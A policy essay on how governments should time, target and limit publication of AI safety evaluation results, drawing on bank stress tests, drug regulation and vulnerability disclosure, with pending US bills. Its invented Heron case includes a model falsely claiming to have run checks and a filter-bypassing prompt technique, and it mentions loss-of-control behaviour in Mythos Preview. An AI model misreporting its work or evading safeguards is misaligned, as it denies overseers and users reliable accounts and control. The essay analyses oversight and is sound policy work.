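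Expiry dates are a good idea in principle, but a fixed period suits AI badly. A result valid for six months would have outlasted the early Mythos Preview by about five months. It would be better for a result to lapse when something relevant changes. In 2024, AISI listed suitable occasions for retesting, including a major model update, a new tool such as web search, and the discovery of a new way around safeguards. Developers would have to tell the evaluator about updates, and the evaluator would have to watch for outside discoveries. Watching for these is particularly important for open-weight models, because people keep finding new ways to use them even though their weights don't change.

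The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues for authorising models repeatedly and monitoring them in use, because some of Mythos's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic began using it internally. Repeated authorisation makes sense for a body with the power to authorise models. AISI lacks that power and can't retest everything, but it could at least mark old reports as out of date.

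Only reassuring results need an expiry date. Once a model has completed an attack, that finding remains true of that version, but an attack that failed may succeed next month with a better prompt or a larger budget.

Governments could also restrict how developers use test results in marketing. US securities law similarly forbids companies to suggest that registering their shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission means the commission has approved them, and a prospectus must tell investors that it hasn't. AISI could put an equivalent term in its agreements with developers. A total ban on mentioning results, like the one that stops banks from disclosing their CAMELS ratings, would go too far, because it would also stop developers from including AISI's criticisms in their system cards. A narrower rule could forbid any claim that a government had approved or cleared a model, and require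 anyone who quotes a result to include the model version, the test conditions and the bad findings.

Such a rule wouldn't bind journalists or law firms. But developers have the largest advertising budgets and the most to gain from the confusion, so it would address much of the problem.

### "Tested by the government"

If governments published nothing, false reassurance would probably get worse, because people would still hear that a government had tested the model but would not see the findings. Customers who know that officials privately review new models under EO 14409 may assume that the officials would have stopped anything dangerous.

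In the invented example, suppose the evaluator tests all 100 models in secret and every one goes on sale, because the scheme is voluntary. A "government-tested" model then still has the original 10 percent chance of being dangerous, but a customer who assumes it passed would put the risk at 3.4 percent, or even zero. Publishing the results would have identified the 11.5 models that the test flagged, more than half of them dangerous.

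Defenders of secrecy can reply that officials sometimes act on what they find, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows that this is possible. If officials kept every flagged model off the market, "tested and still on sale" would mean the same as a pass. But customers can't know how often officials find a problem and let the model go on sale anyway.

Publication also lets people correct each other's mistakes. Epoch AI could trace the argument over Mythos Preview to two different versions because AISI had published results for both and identified which version each result came from. If AISI had kept the results private, people would still have argued about how dangerous the model was, but they would have been less likely to find out that they were talking about different versions.

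## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

A government can let outsiders check its work without publishing everything it knows. It can release a score but keep the test questions secret, describe a weakness without naming the model, or warn hospitals a month before it tells everyone else. Economists who study bank stress tests have worked out when partial disclosure is better than publishing everything or nothing, though their main reason applies poorly to AI.

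### Why vagueness can help banks

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that true information can leave people worse off by arriving too early, which is now called the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose a storm will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each worth $100, and neither farmer knows whose. They can agree to split the surviving crop, so that each is sure of $50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer whose crop will survive refuses. The forecast saves no crops, and it leaves one farmer with $100 and the other with nothing. Both are cautious, so before the forecast they would have preferred a certain $50. Banks also insure one another by lending to whichever runs short of cash, and they may stop if a supervisor announces which bank is likely to need the money.

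Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra reviewed the case for publishing stress tests in 2014 and listed three other drawbacks. A bank may choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are worth more. Investors may overreact to an official figure because each expects the others to react. Traders who get official results for free may also do less research of their own, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices. Flannery and colleagues later found no sign that American analysts did less research. Goldstein and Sapra still favoured disclosure, because it makes both banks and supervisors answer for their decisions.

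In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Goldstein and Yaron Leitner showed that a supervisor may do best by publishing only some of what it knows. Suppose three banks are worth 120, 95 and 70, and investors will fund any group of banks whose average value is at least 100. If the supervisor publishes nothing, investors fund none of the banks, because the three average 95. If it publishes every value, they fund only the first. But if it labels the first two "pass" without giving their values, investors fund both, because the two average 107.5.

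The label works because the strongest bank has 20 to spare and the middle one is only 5 short. The weakest is 30 short, so including it would leave all three unfunded. If the weakest had been worth 90 instead of 70, the three would have averaged about 102, and all of them would have been funded without any disclosure. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, too, disclosing nothing is best when banks look sound enough on average, and some disclosure becomes necessary when they don't, as in early 2009.

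The strongest bank is worse off under this arrangement. Investors value it at 107.5 when it is worth 120, so it would like to prove its true value. If it does, investors no longer group the middle bank with it, and the middle bank loses its funding. The supervisor therefore has to stop strong banks from proving their value, which is one effect of the ban on disclosing CAMELS ratings.

### What carries over to AI

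The investors in this example are treated fairly, because they want an average of 100, get 107.5, and know that "pass" covers banks of different quality. But people exposed to an unsafe AI model often never agreed to the risk. If an evaluator labels a strong model and a weaker one "acceptable", and a criminal uses the weaker one to shut down a clinic's computers, the patients neither accepted that risk nor earned anything from it.

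There is also less to rescue than in banking, because a developer that loses customers over weak safeguards can strengthen them.

The Hirshleifer effect could still appear on a small scale. Hospitals insured against mistakes by AI agents might all pay similar premiums as long as insurers can't tell good models from bad ones. A published ranking would raise the premium for any hospital already committed to a bad model. That is a real loss, but unlike the farmer, who can't move the field, the hospital can change its supplier.

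So the theory gives governments little reason to hide which model is weak. Its more general lesson, that partial disclosure is often best, does apply, because some details would help attackers or spoil a test. An evaluator has to decide what to include, whether to name the model, who should receive the findings, and when.

### Content

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know what the testers found and under what conditions, but rarely needs their prompts. ISED treats openness as the default and suggests that evaluators always publish at least the purpose of the test, how they measured the result, the model version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest.

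Drug regulation offers a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts its reviewers' reports on newly approved drugs after removing trade secrets. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, would let AI developers redact their safety reports in a similar way, but they would have to say what kind of material they removed and why.

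Leaving a result out of a report can reveal that it was bad. If an evaluator publishes biology results when they are reassuring and withholds them when they are alarming, readers will soon assume that a missing result is alarming. US agencies handle a similar problem with the "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists. This protects a secret only if the agency also does it when it has nothing to hide. An evaluator likewise needs a publication rule for each subject that it follows whatever the result.

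### Attribution

Leaving out names can make people more candid. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses, removed identifying details, and made the reports public. Pilots describe errors that nobody else would have known about, and readers can rarely guess who wrote a report because there are so many pilots.

Some proposals for AI take a similar approach. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government receive confidential filings from developers and publish an annual aggregate report. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the president a yearly report that anonymises and combines information on serious safety incidents.

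If a government publishes a result without naming the model, readers will guess among the few leading developers, and may guess wrong. A company wrongly suspected of losing control of a model could clear itself only by opening its own records. Naming the model is therefore usually fairer to the other developers and more useful to buyers. Anonymity makes more sense when every model shares the weakness, because naming one would add nothing.

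### Audience

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as other governments get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix a flaw.

Thurnherr proposes deciding what to share with other governments by how much harm a leak would do. She thinks the British and American institutes should freely share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute with their counterparts abroad. They should decide case by case whether to share results for a released model. They should normally keep results for an unreleased model out of the wider network, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make the developer less willing to cooperate. They might still share those results with a close ally.

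The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can evaluate a model together, but neither country's companies had made that model. Sharing results is harder when the model comes from a country's own companies. Daniel Remler of CNAS warned that giving the NSA the central role under EO 14409 may deter allies who are considering adopting American technology. Allies may well wonder what an intelligence agency has withheld.

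The order provides for trusted partners so that defenders get early warning. A power company that gets a model before the public does can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses. But choosing partners in secret invites suspicions of favouritism. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers and those that release open models fear that customers will move towards closed models that seem to have government approval. The Federation of American Scientists wants the criteria for partners to depend on the work an organisation does.

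Private companies can also choose badly when they decide whom to warn. In June 2017 researchers told Intel that its processors had serious flaws, later known as Meltdown and Spectre. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel warned selected customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the news.

A legislative committee with security clearance can question officials about results that the public can't see. Congress already oversees the intelligence agencies this way. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a select committee on AI that could subpoena company executives, according to Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*.

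Legislators who are told a secret can't always act on it. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate it because the rules kept him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He locked away a copy as proof of his concern. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later. A committee on AI would need technical staff with security clearances, and a way to tell the public that it objects without revealing what it objects to.

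### Timing

Software security has a well-tested way of deciding when to publish a flaw, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, then publishes once a fix is ready or the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in that time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Without a deadline, a maker could delay publication indefinitely and would have less reason to hurry.

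In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier stage to its disclosures. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but doesn't describe the flaw until later.

AI evaluators can adopt the private report and the deadline, but 90 days is too long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 90 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a report published that late could describe a model customers no longer use. The early notice also suits AI less well than software. Every large program has undiscovered flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing of one more, but news that a model's safeguards are weak encourages people to try to get past them.

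Private findings can also become public before the agreed date. Intel and the researchers had planned to disclose Meltdown and Spectre on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out the reason, so the announcement came six days early. An evaluator should therefore have a public statement ready from the day it makes a private report.

Most findings don't need a fix before publication, and the natural time to publish them is the day the model is released. Publishing earlier would let outsiders debate whether the developer should release the model, but the developer may still change it or cancel it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Publishing much later leaves people using the model without a warning the government already has. The main exception is open-weight models, for which governments should publish warnings before the weights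 are released.

### One evaluation with four findings

An invented case shows how these choices combine. A government institute tests a closed model called Heron four weeks before its release and finds that:

- Heron completes a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts.
- One prompting technique gets past its filters against writing scam emails in 34 of 40 attempts. The developer will need until three weeks after launch to fix this.
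- On a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology work, 12 of 40 novices succeed with Heron's help, compared with 11 of 40 who use only a search engine.
- In 6 of 200 office tasks, Heron tells its user that it has run a check that it actually skipped.

The table gives a defensible way to publish each one.

| Finding | What the public gets | Who gets more | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber score | Heron's name, the score and the test conditions | Operators of critical systems get a warning two weeks early | Release day |
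| Safeguard weakness | Heron's name, how serious the weakness was and when the developer fixed it | The developer gets everything; allied institutes get enough to test other models | After the fix, or 30 days after launch at the latest |
| Biology result | A yearly statement that covers all tested models without naming them | Health agencies and a cleared committee get Heron's own result | Yearly |
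| False reports | Heron's name, the rate, some sample transcripts and the developer's reply | The developer gets every transcript | Release day |

Once Heron is on sale, publishing its cyber score will help defenders more than attackers. The institute should still classify any part of the score that depends on software flaws known only to an intelligence agency. If the unfixed weakness lets users get Heron's help with hacking as well as scams, a high score published on release day would alert attackers to a powerful tool whose safeguards they could bypass. In that case, the institute should ask the developer to postpone the launch. If the developer refuses, the institute should withhold the score until the weakness is fixed and warn defenders privately in the meantime.

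If the developer misses the 30-day deadline, the institute should publish how serious the weakness is but not the technique. This will encourage some scammers to look for the technique, but the institute has to accept that if developers are to take the deadline seriously. Evidence that criminals are already using the technique would justify an immediate warning. If other companies' models turn out to have the same weakness, the institute may need to give all the developers more time to repair it. If Heron were an open-weight model, the institute would have no reason to wait for a complete repair, because none would be possible.

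The biology result is less reassuring and harder to publish than it seems. Heron's users did 2.5 percentage points better, but with groups this small the 95 percent interval runs from about 17 points worse to 22 points better, so the study can't rule out substantial help. The bigger problem is that if the institute announces that Heron gave novices no measurable help and then says nothing about its successor, readers will conclude that the successor did help. The institute can avoid this by keeping individual biology results out of every named report. It could name Heron if it had already committed to publishing a broad rating for every model, including the worrying ones, but it would have to be sure it could keep that promise.

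The institute should publish its findings on Heron's false reports in the most detail. Customers need to know that the model sometimes claims to have done work it hasn't, and this information would be of almost no use to an attacker. The institute should still keep some of the test scenarios private. If it discovers that its own instructions confused Heron, it should rerun the test before publishing and report both sets of results.

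### What state laws and pending bills require

American legislators have mostly put the duty to publish on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires larger developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in spring 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stricter state proposals have failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state proposals that became law as modest and similar to what the industry already does.

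The FRONTIER Act would make similar duties national and add outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

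| Document | Who would publish it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Every frontier developer | By release day |
| Yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | Large developers | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| Licensed verifier's assessment, at least every six months | Very large developers | Within 30 days of receiving it |
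| Final emergency order restricting a model | Secretary of Commerce | No deadline given |

A developer could delay publishing the first of these reports while, for security reasons, it offered the model only under confidentiality, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department. A release to trusted partners would probably qualify. Banks and power companies might then use a model for months while the public had no official information about it.

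The provision in the last row of the table is the closest the bill comes to having the government publish its own findings about a named model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department had published relevant test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making the formal finding and include the assessment in the final order. But a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days, wouldn't have to be public. Four congressional committees would get a copy within three days. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar episode could end before any final order was issued. The Secretary would have to publish an explanation when formally withdrawing a provisional order, but not if the order expired.

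Under the bill, some of Heron's results would be published and others might not. The developer would have to publish the results of its own cyber and biology assessments, but could redact details of the safeguard weakness. A later developer could also redact an alarming biology result, but it would have to disclose the redaction and justify it on grounds such as public safety, and readers could infer most of what they wanted to know from that. Heron's false reports might not appear at all, because the bill counts deception as a reportable incident only when a model uses it to escape its developer's controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The bill also excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

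Leaving publication to companies has a poor record in medicine. For decades the FDA generally kept its letters refusing to approve drugs confidential and let companies describe them. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the agency, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

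The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. Developers may not knowingly give a false impression in their reports on new models, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Each verifier would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep it from the government. But the government's copies would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, but journalists and rival companies could not.

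The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose test results, methods or thresholds that concern catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois measures as the bill's targets. If Congress chose weak publication rules, the states couldn't make up for them.

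Other proposals focus on testing or on informing Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run compulsory tests of the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says lawmakers would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and updates at least once a year. An earlier, broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have written CAISI into law and had it develop voluntary standards, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

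None of these federal bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. On 16 September Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to set a date and said the vote might not come until the following year, according to *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). The remarks Mark reports don't support Faisal's claim that Guthrie ruled out progress altogether.

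Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline. Faisal reports that it would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, and allow orders to correct serious risks. Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the publication rules in the July text may change before a vote.
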